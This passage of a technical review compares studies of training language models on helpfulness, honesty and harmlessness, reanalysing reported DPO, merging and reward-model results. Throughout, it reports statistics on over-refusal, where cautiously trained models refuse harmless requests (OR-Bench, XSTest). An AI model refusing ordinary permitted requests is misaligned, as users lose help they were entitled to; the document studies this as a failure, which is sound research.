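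Yang and colleagues are more pessimistic about their results, concluding that a mixture made without regard to conflict performs poorly on every objective. This is fair for Mistral, but on Llama-3 it holds only if models trained on pairs of objectives count as individual training. The model trained on helpfulness and honesty data scored 56.00 on honesty, and the one trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data answered 58.86% of harmless requests, both at least slightly ahead of the three-way mixture. But each of those models was trained on two objectives. If they do better than both the single-objective models and the three-way mixture, the mixture's weaker results can't be explained simply by its training on more than one objective.

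### Which objectives help each other

Yang and colleagues also claim that training on helpfulness improves all three objectives, while honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. They score harmlessness as the average of SaladBench and OR-Bench, and the claim depends heavily on that choice.

Honesty training lowered Llama-3's harmlessness average from 59.07 to 57.07 because the model answered fewer of the harmless requests in OR-Bench (21.95%, down from 26.97%). Its safety score on SaladBench rose slightly, from 91.16 to 92.18. Mistral showed the same pattern with larger changes, as its safety score rose by 5.9 points and its OR-Bench score fell by 13.9. In both cases, honesty training made the model more cautious in general.

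Helpfulness training had the reverse effect on harmlessness, raising the harmlessness average for both models. The safety score fell by 1.3 points on Llama-3 and 3.2 on Mistral, but both models answered many more harmless requests. If over-refusal counted as a failure of helpfulness, as a user with an innocent question would see it, the same results would show that helpfulness training improved helpfulness and hurt harmlessness.

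Even by the researchers' own scoring, Mistral's honesty score fell from 62.17 to 60.60 after helpfulness training, so the claim that such training improves honesty does not hold for that model. Harmlessness training lowered the honesty score by 3.2 points on Mistral, but only from 53.50 to 53.33 on Llama-3, a difference of one answer in 600. The evidence that harmlessness training weakens honesty therefore comes entirely from Mistral.

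*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) gives a more specific account of over-refusal. When developers mix separate helpfulness and safety datasets, no single pair rewards an answer for being both safe and useful. The model can then easily satisfy the safety pairs with a stock refusal that contains almost no information, which makes it less helpful. The Mistral scores partly fit this account, because Mistral did 5 points worse on OR-Bench after harmlessness training and under 2 points worse after training on the mixture. The Llama-3 scores don't fit, because harmlessness training left its rate of refusing harmless requests about the same and the mixture reduced it by 8 points. Llama-3 began by refusing nearly three-quarters of those requests, so it had far more room to improve than Mistral.

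### More than the objectives changed

Measuring interference requires training the joint and single-objective models on the same pairs for each objective, but Yang and colleagues don't say how many pairs they used for any model. At a ratio of 1:10, the mixture may have contained fewer honesty pairs than the honesty model was trained on, in which case some of Mistral's three-point loss comes from having less honesty data. The mixture may also have contained more honesty pairs, because it includes UltraFeedback, which belongs to neither single-objective group.

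The missing counts also make it hard to tell how many updates each model received. With one pass in batches of 128, a group of 1,280 pairs gives ten updates and a group of 128,000 gives a thousand. The harmlessness model for Llama-3 differs from the starting model by little more than a point on each of the four measures. Harmlessness data may have little effect on a model that is already 91% safe, or UltraSafety may have supplied too few pairs for more than a few updates.

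The mixture's extra datasets can have their own effects, and Mistral's arithmetic is a fairly clear example. Most of the mixture's deficit in helpfulness comes from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, on which the mixture scored 41.70 and the helpfulness model 47.38. None of the three single-objective models scored much below 46, but the helpfulness-and-harmlessness model scored 41.77 and the helpfulness-and-honesty model 43.14. The most natural explanation is that UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF or Nectar damaged Mistral's arithmetic, and that the mixture scored lower because it included them, not necessarily because it combined three objectives.

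Honesty on Mistral has a similar problem. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar scored 50.60, nearly 12 points below its starting score and by far the largest loss of honesty in the experiment. The same data raised honesty on Llama-3 by a point. The Mistral model trained on the mixture, which includes both datasets, still scored 62.00, so the honesty data, or the amount of other data, must have offset most of the harm. The two datasets could still account for some of the remaining gap between this model and the honesty model.

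Seven of the eight helpfulness tests check for correct answers or working programs, so they measure knowledge, mathematics and coding. Only MT-Bench could capture Askell and colleagues' idea of a helpful assistant, one that makes a clear attempt and asks for missing details. Yang and colleagues average MT-Bench's 1-to-10 marks with the other tests' percentages without rescaling them, so MT-Bench has almost no influence on the average. On MT-Bench alone, the mixture beat the helpfulness model on Llama-3 (8.48 against 8.33) and lost to it on Mistral (7.69 against 7.80). This is the same split between the two models as before, but MT-Bench's 80 questions are too few to establish differences this small.

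A single hallucination test measures honesty. A model that admits uncertainty more often would probably do well on it, and so might one that says less, but the test hardly measures a model's honesty about its own abilities. It has only 500 prompts, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly 3 points if their errors are independent. Mistral's 3.2-point loss on honesty is therefore about one standard error, though the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because both models answer the same prompts. Its 4.3-point loss on safety is more than three standard errors because SaladBench has many more prompts, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it.

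The honesty scores may also come from different numbers of prompts. With 500 prompts, every score would be a multiple of 0.2, but the starting scores of 53.50 and 62.17 aren't. Both would fit 600 prompts, while the two trained Mistral models' scores of 65.20 and 62.00 would fit 500. If the number of prompts did vary, comparisons with the starting model are less reliable than comparisons between the trained ones.

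Yang and colleagues varied the random seed when they tested the stability of merging, but they report no repeated runs of DPO itself, so these results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. They also kept the best of several settings for each single-objective model and the best of three ratios for the mixture, which tends to inflate scores slightly. In April 2025 the first author's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, offered the ten models trained on single and paired groups but none of the mixtures or training data, so outsiders could check only half of the comparison.

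### Choosing the data, or merging the models

If conflict between datasets caused the losses on Mistral, removing the conflicting data should reduce them. Yang and colleagues selected data from the full pool in two ways. One used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on several qualities separately. The other used Hummer, a method that measures how much the objectives in a preference dataset conflict, using GPT-4's judgements. They kept this measure below 20%.

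Both helped. On Llama-3, the Hummer mixture scored 55.60 on honesty, 92.10 on safety and 50.11 on OR-Bench. It beat the honesty model on honesty and was within 0.3 points of the harmlessness model on safety. On Mistral, it recovered the lost helpfulness (42.50, against 42.48 for the helpfulness model), but honesty stayed at 62.05 and safety reached only 81.85. Selection therefore helped least with the two objectives that had the largest losses. Either Hummer doesn't measure the conflict responsible, or the losses have another cause, such as too few honesty and harmlessness pairs.

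Merging avoids a joint training run. It subtracts the original weights from each of the five models trained on the five groups to find what training changed. An existing method, Task Singular Vector Merging (TSVM), then breaks each layer's change into directions, ranks them by strength and keeps the strongest. It adjusts the directions from different models so that they overlap as little as possible, and adds them to the original weights.

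The researchers' own method, RESM, modifies TSVM in two ways. In each layer, it gives more weight to the models with the most unusually large changes, defined as those more than three standard deviations above the average for their row of the weight matrix. It also varies the number of directions it keeps in each layer, depending on how many weights barely changed.

Yang and colleagues summarise each method by its normalised gain, which is its average percentage improvement over the starting model on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table gives the normalised gain for the main methods, calculated from their individual test scores.

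| Method | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Heuristic mixture | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Mixture selected with ArmoRM | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Mixture selected with Hummer | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| Plain average of the five models' weights | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| TSVM merge | 13.0% | 2.4% |

Yang and colleagues report higher figures for ArmoRM and Hummer on Llama-3, 7.68% and 10.16%, because their printed averages don't match the scores beside them. The ranking is the same either way. RESM reached 3.36% on Mistral. In their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, they put RESM's advantage at 2% to 5% over mixing data and 1% to 3% over earlier merging methods.

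The helpfulness model beats the heuristic mixture in both columns, but the normalised gain gives a lot of weight to answering harmless requests, particularly on Llama-3, where the OR-Bench score started at only 26.97. Harmlessness accounts for 11 of TSVM's 13 points there. TSVM raised the OR-Bench score to 67.76, while the safety score fell from 91.16 to 89.43. A developer worried about over-refusal would be very pleased with this model, but one mainly concerned about dangerous answers would prefer the heuristic mixture, which had a safety score of 92.06.

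Merging, like mixing, failed to improve Mistral's honesty. All twelve existing merging methods that Yang and colleagues tried left honesty below the starting model's 62.17, and RESM scored 61.50, although one of the five models they merged had reached 65.20. Another of the five, the damaged helpfulness-and-harmlessness model, scored 50.60 and may have pulled the result down. If so, the failure to improve honesty has more to do with particular data than with the pooled DPO loss, because merging never uses a pooled loss across the five groups.

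An earlier paper with the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), had already compared the two approaches across six languages and found that merging improved safety by up to 10% and general performance by up to 8%. Neither paper's result proves that objectives interfere during joint training. Merging can combine the strengths of models trained with different settings, and the best of a dozen merging methods is likely to look good partly by luck. The plain average, which involves no such choice, beat the heuristic mixture on Llama-3 but not on Mistral.

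Yang and colleagues also trained in sequence, first on the helpfulness-and-honesty group, then on helpfulness and harmlessness, and then on helpfulness. On Llama-3, honesty went from 56.0 after the first stage to 52.2 after the second and 53.2 after the third, slightly below where it had begun. The share of harmless requests answered went from 40% to 78% and then 72%. Mistral's honesty went from 61.3 to 56.4 and then 57.4. The heuristic mixture scored higher on honesty than the full sequence, by 1.5 points on Llama-3 and 4.6 on Mistral. Some of that advantage may come from extra honesty data, though, because the sequence left out the three datasets labelled only for honesty or harmlessness. Honesty also came first in the sequence, so it had the most time to decline.

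### Other experiments with several objectives

Bhandari and colleagues controlled the amount of data much better. They gave each objective up to 9,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and 7,000 in UltraFeedback. But in each setting they trained on two objectives one after the other, so their results are more relevant to forgetting than to joint training.

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) comes closer to a three-way comparison, with truthfulness in place of harmlessness. Its method, MAH-DPO, gives the language model a separate output head for each objective, and the objectives share the rest of the network. This design resembles the linear networks that Hu and colleagues analysed.

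| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Merged DPO models ("DPO soup") | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 |
| Multi-Objective DPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
| MAH-DPO, heads combined | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |
| Reinforcement learning on the averaged reward | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |

All three DPO methods improved on the starting model on every measure, and MAH-DPO improved most. Reinforcement learning on a single averaged reward achieved the highest helpfulness but lowered honesty and truthfulness below their starting values. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can therefore improve together, depending partly on how the developer combines them. However, these gains are relative to the starting model, and a model trained for honesty alone might have scored above 0.369. Merging also ranked below both DPO methods that train on several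 objectives at once, whereas Yang and colleagues found that their best merge beat ordinary mixing.

Researchers disagree about whether separate or joint training causes the trade-offs between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, attribute the trade-offs to methods that optimise each objective in isolation, and propose TrinityX, a system of specialised modules, to coordinate the three. Yang and colleagues instead attribute them to mixing the objectives in training.

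*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared single-objective and joint DPO on toxicity and emotional awareness, and found that joint training reduced toxicity less. DPO on toxicity labels alone lowered the toxicity score by 0.243. The reduction was 0.084 smaller when the model was trained on both objectives, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.022). The joint model reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained only on emotional awareness, so the toxicity labels seem to have added little once the second objective was present. The DPO models were indistinguishable on emotional awareness.

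## How the effect depends on which two objectives are trained

Training on one objective can lower a model's score on another, leave it unchanged or raise it. Bhandari and colleagues measured this for four pairs of objectives: helpfulness and harmlessness from HH-RLHF, the same two from PKU-SafeRLHF, verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, and instruction-following and honesty from UltraFeedback. For each pair, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then the other, in both orders. They scored the model on both objectives after each stage, so each run also provides scores for a model trained on only one objective.

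All runs used LoRA weights equal to about 1% of the model's size, a β of 0.3, one pass through the data and a single random seed. Each training stage lasted about 281 updates on HH-RLHF, 875 on UltraFeedback and only 58 or 69 on HelpSteer2, which yielded about 2,000 pairs per objective.

### Reward margin and relative accuracy

Bhandari and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to the chosen and rejected answers in pairs held back from training. They did not have the model write answers of its own. They reported the average reward margin, always measured against the original model, and relative preference accuracy, which is the percentage of pairs with a positive margin (a margin of exactly zero counts as half). By definition, the original model has an average margin of 0 and an accuracy of 50%.

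Margins measure how training changed the model's preference between the two answers, so an accuracy of 40% means that training shifted the preference towards the rejected answer in 60% of pairs. The model may still favour the chosen answer in most of them.

The average margin can rise while accuracy falls, because accuracy depends only on how many margins are positive, not on their size. Suppose the margins on four test pairs are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which gives an average of 0.25 and an accuracy of 75%. If more training changes them to 3, 3, −0.5 and −0.5, the large gains on the first two pairs raise the average to 1.25, but accuracy falls to 50% because the third margin is now negative.

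### Training on one objective

The first stage shows how training on each objective affects the other.

| Dataset | Trained on | Accuracy on that objective | Accuracy on the other objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0% | 38.1% (helpfulness) |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 66.1% | 41.1% (harmlessness) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6% | 51.4% (helpfulness) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 67.3% | 73.5% (harmlessness) |
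| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1% | 51.2% (coherence) |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0% | 45.3% (verbosity) |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | 85.1% | 84.3% (honesty) |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 82.4% | 85.8% (instruction-following) |

On HH-RLHF, training on both objectives made the model worse at each, with drops of 9 and 12 points. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the choice of test pairs can't explain drops this large. Since the two halves of this dataset rarely share a prompt, the drops must come from how the model generalised. For example, it may have learned from the red-teaming chats to favour cautious answers, and then favoured them for ordinary requests too.

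PKU-SafeRLHF has labels for the same two objectives, but the results are quite different. Training on helpfulness raised harmlessness accuracy (to 73.5%) more than it raised helpfulness accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues note that most of the chosen answers in their helpfulness pairs were benign, so many of those pairs probably rewarded the safer answer as well. Whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict therefore depends on the dataset.

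On UltraFeedback, the model learned each objective at least as well from the other objective's labels as from its own. Honesty accuracy reached 84.3% after instruction-following training and 82.4% after honesty training. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the transfer suggests that the two sets of labels teach nearly the same objective. GPT-4 scored the same answers on both qualities, and a good answer will often score well on both. Some of the transfer could also be memorisation if prompts in one objective's training pairs reappear in the other's test pairs.

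### Adding the second objective

Bhandari and colleagues ran both orders, so each single-objective model can be compared with two models that were trained on the same pairs and also on the other objective's pairs, either afterwards or beforehand. They don't make this comparison themselves.

| Objective | Trained alone | Then trained on the other objective | Trained on the other objective first |
|---|---|---|---|
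| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2 coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback instruction-following | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback honesty | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

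On HH-RLHF, training on a second objective undid part of what the model had learned from the first. Its helpfulness margin fell from 0.731 to 0.228 after harmlessness training, a loss of 69%. In the reverse order, its harmlessness margin fell from 0.925 to 0.707 after helpfulness training. Final accuracy on both objectives was still above the original model's 50%.

The order of training made surprisingly little difference, so forgetting, the usual explanation, does not seem to account for the lower scores. If the model had forgotten its earlier training, the objective trained last should have scored close to the single-objective model. Helpfulness reached only 57.8% when trained last, well below the single-objective model's 66.1%.

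The margins suggest that this is because the two objectives' effects on helpfulness roughly add up, whichever is trained first. Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.508 when it came first and by 0.503 when it came second. Helpfulness training raised the same margin by 0.731 when it came first and by 0.791 when it came second. The pattern holds less well for the harmlessness margin, which helpfulness training lowered by 0.362 when it came first and by 0.218 when it came second.

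If the same two effects operated in a joint run, the joint model would have a helpfulness margin of about 0.25, compared with 0.731 for the single-objective model. The actual margin would probably be higher, because a joint run trains on both kinds of pairs throughout and DPO gives more weight to pairs whose margins have fallen, so it can correct the damage during training.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training doubled the average helpfulness margin from 0.622 to 1.230 but lowered accuracy by 10 points, which shows why one measure isn't enough. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer evidence of damage. The most likely explanation is that the margin grew a great deal on a minority of helpfulness pairs, those in which the more helpful answer was also much safer. Many harmlessness pairs in this dataset contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, and training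 on them produced an average harmlessness margin of 14.071, about 15 times the HH-RLHF figure. Later helpfulness training raised it to 16.930.

On HelpSteer2, both objectives lost accuracy in both orders. Verbosity's margin fell by 7%, from 4.048 to 3.776, while coherence's much smaller margin fell by 22%. Answer length probably inflates the verbosity margins, because the chosen answers in verbosity pairs tend to be longer. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so small changes per token add up to more in longer answers.

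UltraFeedback is the only combination in which both objectives improved in both orders. However, the models trained on both objectives were also trained on 14,000 pairs instead of 7,000. If the two sets of labels are nearly interchangeable, the improvement is roughly what we would expect from more data for one objective.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the result depends on how the objectives are related, the strength of the labels and the order of training. Their comparison can't separate these causes, since the four datasets also differ in size, number of updates and types of prompt. The evidence for an effect of order is the weakest, because most of the gaps between the last two columns are under three points and come from one run each. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) used DPO to train two much smaller models (135 million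 and 500 million parameters) on several sources of preference data in different orders. Changing the order altered the results by about as much as repeating the training.

Another way to compare combinations is to measure how extra training on one objective affects the others. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Hummer*, where they define alignment dimension conflict, the measure that Yang and colleagues later used to select data. They train a reward model on the whole dataset, then make a copy for each objective and train it further on that objective alone. For each copy, they square the drops in accuracy on the other objectives and average them, counting any gain as zero. A copy with drops of 6 and 2 points and one gain scores (36 + 4 + 0) / 3, or about 13. They then average the scores of all the copies. The measure detects the kind of damage seen on HH-RLHF, but it can't distinguish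 objectives that help each other from objectives that have no effect on each other.

### Which preferences change

Bhandari and colleagues also followed individual pairs from the first stage to the second, because an average can hide changes in opposite directions. They used a different margin here, the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, with no reference model.

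In every combination, later training strengthened some earlier preferences and weakened others. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, the margin was higher than before for 39% of helpfulness pairs and lower for most of the rest. When helpfulness was trained second, the margin rose for 48% of harmlessness pairs. The share of pairs with a higher margin was 72% for harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF and about 80% for both objectives on UltraFeedback.

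They then sorted the pairs by their margin after the first stage, split them into quarters and calculated the average change in each quarter. Positive numbers here are gains.

| First objective, then second | Lowest margins | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
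| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, then honesty | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 |

Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF did the most damage to the helpfulness preferences that had been strongest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since pairs in the top quarter are there partly because of chance errors in their first-stage margins, so their margins tend to shrink when measured again. Regression to the mean can't explain the results on PKU-SafeRLHF or UltraFeedback, where the strongest preferences gained the most.

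The two kinds of margin don't always change in the same direction. After coherence training on HelpSteer2, the per-token margin rose for 61% of verbosity pairs, although the average reward margin and the accuracy both fell. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of the effect of length, which matters more for verbosity than for any other objective.

### What the gradients show

These losses may occur because the two objectives require opposite changes to the model's weights. A gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the training loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. At intervals during the second stage, Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradient for the current objective with the gradient for the earlier one, which they calculated on one fixed batch of pairs.

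They measured the cosine of the angle between the two objectives' gradients. At a cosine of −1, the gradients point in opposite directions, so a small step that improves one objective worsens the other. At 1, the same small step improves both. At 0, the gradients are at right angles, and a small enough step for one objective leaves the other unchanged.

The average cosine in the eight runs ranged from −0.007 to +0.028. On HH-RLHF, where performance on both objectives fell, it was −0.004 in one training order and −0.007 in the other. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause, though they call the evidence suggestive rather than causal. They suggest gradual drift, unequal label strength or the lack of further training on the earlier pairs as other explanations.

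The measurements make strong and lasting opposition unlikely, at least in the LoRA weights and on the pairs in that batch, so training methods that correct for opposing gradients would have had little to correct. But a cosine near zero reveals little about how training on one objective affects the other. In the UltraFeedback runs, honesty training raised the instruction-following margin by 6.9 with an average cosine of +0.004, and instruction-following training raised the honesty margin by 7.8 with a cosine of −0.001. The cosine was also close to zero when training on one objective hurt the other.

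Noise could be responsible, because the gradient from a small batch reflects the wording of those particular answers as well as the objective. Even two batches from the same objective might produce nearly orthogonal gradients. Bhandari and colleagues don't report the cosine between such batches, which would show how high it gets when there is no conflict.

A cosine of −0.007 may not be negligible, because two random directions in the space of 84 million LoRA weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0001. Even slight opposition between the gradients could add up to a real loss if it persists over hundreds of updates. The experiment measured the cosine only five to eight times per run, so it could have missed a short period of stronger opposition. It also did not test how the gradients would behave if all the model's weights were trainable.

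Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second stage undid the changes from the first. The second stage moved the LoRA weights by 5% to 16% of their overall size after the first stage, at almost exactly a right angle to them. LoRA adds pairs of matrices, and by default the software fills one of each pair with random numbers and the other with zeros. With this experiment's settings, the random numbers alone would give the weights an overall size of about 48.9, and the reported sizes after the first stage are between 48.8 and 49.4, however long the stage lasted. The check therefore mostly compares the second stage's changes with the random starting values, so a right angle would be expected whether or not the second stage undid the first stage's changes.

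### Sequential against joint training

Bhandari and colleagues did not train a joint model, so their results don't show whether shuffling the pairs together would have prevented the losses. Researchers who work on sequential training often assume it would. *COPR* (2024), for example, treats retraining on old and new preference data together as the upper bound for sequential methods. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026), a general study of neural networks that does not involve DPO, gives some support to this view. It found that training on all the data at once helped even when every instalment came from the same distribution, so no change of task could have caused a conflict.

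Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *LifeAlign*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets in sequence, on all six jointly, and on each one alone. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, scored the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The datasets appear below in training order.

| Dataset | Alone | Joint | After the full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara-Preferences (instruction-following) | 52.7 | 52.9 | 34.7 |
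| HC3 (human-quality answers) | 53.1 | 56.4 | 37.7 |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 45.8 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 55.1 | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Safe-RLHF (safety) | 52.9 | 60.1 | 43.1 |
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 69.5 | 68.6 | 66.9 |
| Average | 54.8 | 57.0 | 44.5 |

(The paper prints a sequential average of 39.7, which doesn't match its own scores for the six datasets.)

Joint training clearly beat sequential training on four datasets, including helpfulness, where the gap was 19 points. It also matched or beat the single-dataset models on four datasets, and trailed them by about one point on helpfulness and factual accuracy. The largest gains from joint training were on the two safety datasets. The joint model was trained on both, so these gains may come from more safety data rather than from different objectives helping each other.

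However, every stage began with supervised fine-tuning at a learning rate 20 times higher than the one for DPO. This fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, may have caused much of the forgetting, so we can't tell from this experiment how DPO alone would have behaved. Drawing 20% of the training examples in each new stage from earlier datasets raised the final average to 49.1. Li and colleagues reached 57.4 with their own method, which also replays old pairs and filters each change to the weights before adding it.

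Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, used DPO alone, on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They added harmless but unhelpful refusals to the dataset to sharpen the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, SPO, trains on helpfulness first, then includes the resulting reward margin in the loss for harmlessness, much as Multi-Objective DPO does. They report how often GPT-4 preferred SPO's answers to those of each other model, so a lower number means the other model did better.

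| SPO's opponent | 7B, helpfulness | 7B, harmlessness | 13B, helpfulness | 13B, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness only | 47.9% | 63.3% | 47.2% | 76.1% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 64.6% | 48.1% | 64.0% | 51.8% |
| DPO on mixed labels | 87.3% | 57.7% | 59.9% | 58.6% |
| DPO on helpfulness, then harmlessness | 81.5% | 41.9% | 81.5% | 57.5% |

Lou and colleagues used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and prompts from HH-RLHF. At 7 billion parameters, sequential DPO did better against SPO than mixed DPO did on both helpfulness and harmlessness. At 13 billion, the mixed model was much more helpful than the sequential one and about equally harmless. They found that the larger sequential model had overfitted to harmlessness and always gave extremely simple, harmless answers.

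The mixed model did worse than each single-objective model on that model's own objective. This looks like interference, but the results probably underestimate joint training because of how the researchers labelled the mixed data. Each pair had one combined label that put harmlessness first, and when both answers were harmless, the label was chosen at random, so the model couldn't learn helpfulness from those pairs.

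A simpler experiment by Lou and colleagues shows that sequential DPO can erase earlier preferences even when the objectives are compatible. They trained a model on four objectives in turn, each rewarding answers that contained a particular marker. A single answer could easily contain all four. After sequential DPO, 99.7% of answers contained the last marker, but only 10.7% contained the first, 1.3% the second and 0% the third. Sequential training did not erase UltraFeedback's objectives, probably because each set of pairs also rewarded the behaviour learned from the other. The marker pairs did not reward keeping the earlier markers. Joint training would avoid this problem by including all four objectives throughout.

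Adding an objective later can still work well if the new pairs suit the model. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) started from Zephyr, an open chat model already trained with DPO for helpfulness, and gave it a second round of DPO on about 1,500 safety prompts that Zephyr had answered harmfully. The share of harmless answers on a set of provocative prompts rose from 63% to 74%, and the score on AlpacaEval, a helpfulness test, rose from 11.0 to 13.1. A joint run from the same base model, on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 general safety pairs, scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval but gave harmless answers only 40% of the time. The two approaches used different safety data, so the gap may be due more to the choice of pairs than to the order of training.

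## Helpfulness and harmlessness

In 2022, before DPO existed, Bai and colleagues studied how helpfulness and harmlessness interact in reward models. They trained models of several sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The mixtures ran from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, the number of red-teaming comparisons available.

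A model trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on the other kind, so it must have learned a rule that gives the wrong answer there. This may be because the better reply usually engages with the request in a helpfulness chat but holds back in a red-teaming chat. Bhandari and colleagues found the same reversal in their DPO runs on HH-RLHF, with about 40% accuracy on the untrained objective.

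Training on both kinds of comparison removed the reversal. For the larger models, average accuracy on the two tests rose steeply as the mixture moved away from either extreme and then levelled off, so the exact proportions hardly mattered. Smaller models improved more gradually and had a clearer peak in the middle. Because the total number of comparisons was fixed, an even mixture had only 21,000 for each objective, half as many as a single-objective set. Any loss compared with a single-objective model therefore combines the effect of less data for that objective with interference from the other.

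Bai and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by keeping all the data and changing the weight λ of one objective:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest. This fits the theory that, when objectives have separate prompts, their weights stop mattering once a model is flexible enough. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the reply accordingly, and that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. When they also mixed in comparisons of summaries, large models lost no accuracy on any task, which led Bai and colleagues to regard the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as fairly unusual.

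### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, made a similar comparison with more varied tests. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, one for each combination of six small language models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families, three random seeds, and three training sets (helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs or both). The mixed models were trained on all the pairs used for the single-objective models, so a worse result on either objective would not be due to having fewer pairs for it.

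The evaluation used 17 helpfulness tasks and eight harmlessness tasks. Each task's score is the percentage of cases in which the model rated the correct answer highest. Some tasks offer more than two answers, so chance is below 50% on those. The table gives averages calculated from the reported task scores and some individual results.

| Test | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Mixed model |
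|---|---|---|---|
| All helpfulness tasks | 51.3 | 43.9 | 50.3 |
| AlpacaEval (easy) | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| LLMBar (four adversarial sets) | 26.9 | 67.0 | 27.0 |
| All harmlessness tasks | 30.5 | 70.8 | 60.6 |
| Dangerous requests, refusal is correct | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| XSTest, refusal is correct | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, answering is correct | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |

The mixed model is one point behind the helpfulness model on helpfulness and ten points behind the harmlessness model on harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two objectives interfere substantially. The clearest evidence comes from the dangerous requests, where the mixed model preferred the refusal in 42% of cases, compared with 96% for the harmlessness model.

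The mixed model compares better on XSTest, which combines unsafe requests with safe ones that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. The harmlessness model preferred the refusal almost every time, so it scored 98.7% on the unsafe requests and 5.8% on the safe ones, an average of 52%. The helpfulness model did the reverse and averaged 51%. A model that ignored the request and always preferred refusals would average 50%. The mixed model averaged 75% and was the only one of the three that could usefully tell the two kinds of request apart. It learned this distinction from training on both kinds of data, though it scored lower than the harmlessness model on unsafe requests and lower than the helpfulness model on safe ones.

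The adversarial LLMBar sets include answers that look helpful but don't do what the user asked. The harmlessness model did much better on them than the helpfulness model, and Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to misleading answers. A simpler explanation may be that the model learned to rank answers lower when they look rich and eager, since it scored only 18% on the easy AlpacaEval pairs. That preference would raise its score on the adversarial sets, which are designed to catch such answers. The mixed model scored 27% on the adversarial sets, the same as the helpfulness model.

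Tanwar and Atanasova also calculated "behavioural retention", the share of cases that the mixed model gets right among those that at least one single-objective model gets right. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. But when one single-objective model nearly always prefers refusals and the other nearly always prefers answers, at least one of them is right in almost every case, so retention nearly equals the mixed model's accuracy. On the XSTest requests that call for refusal, for example, retention is 0.864 and accuracy is 86.1%.

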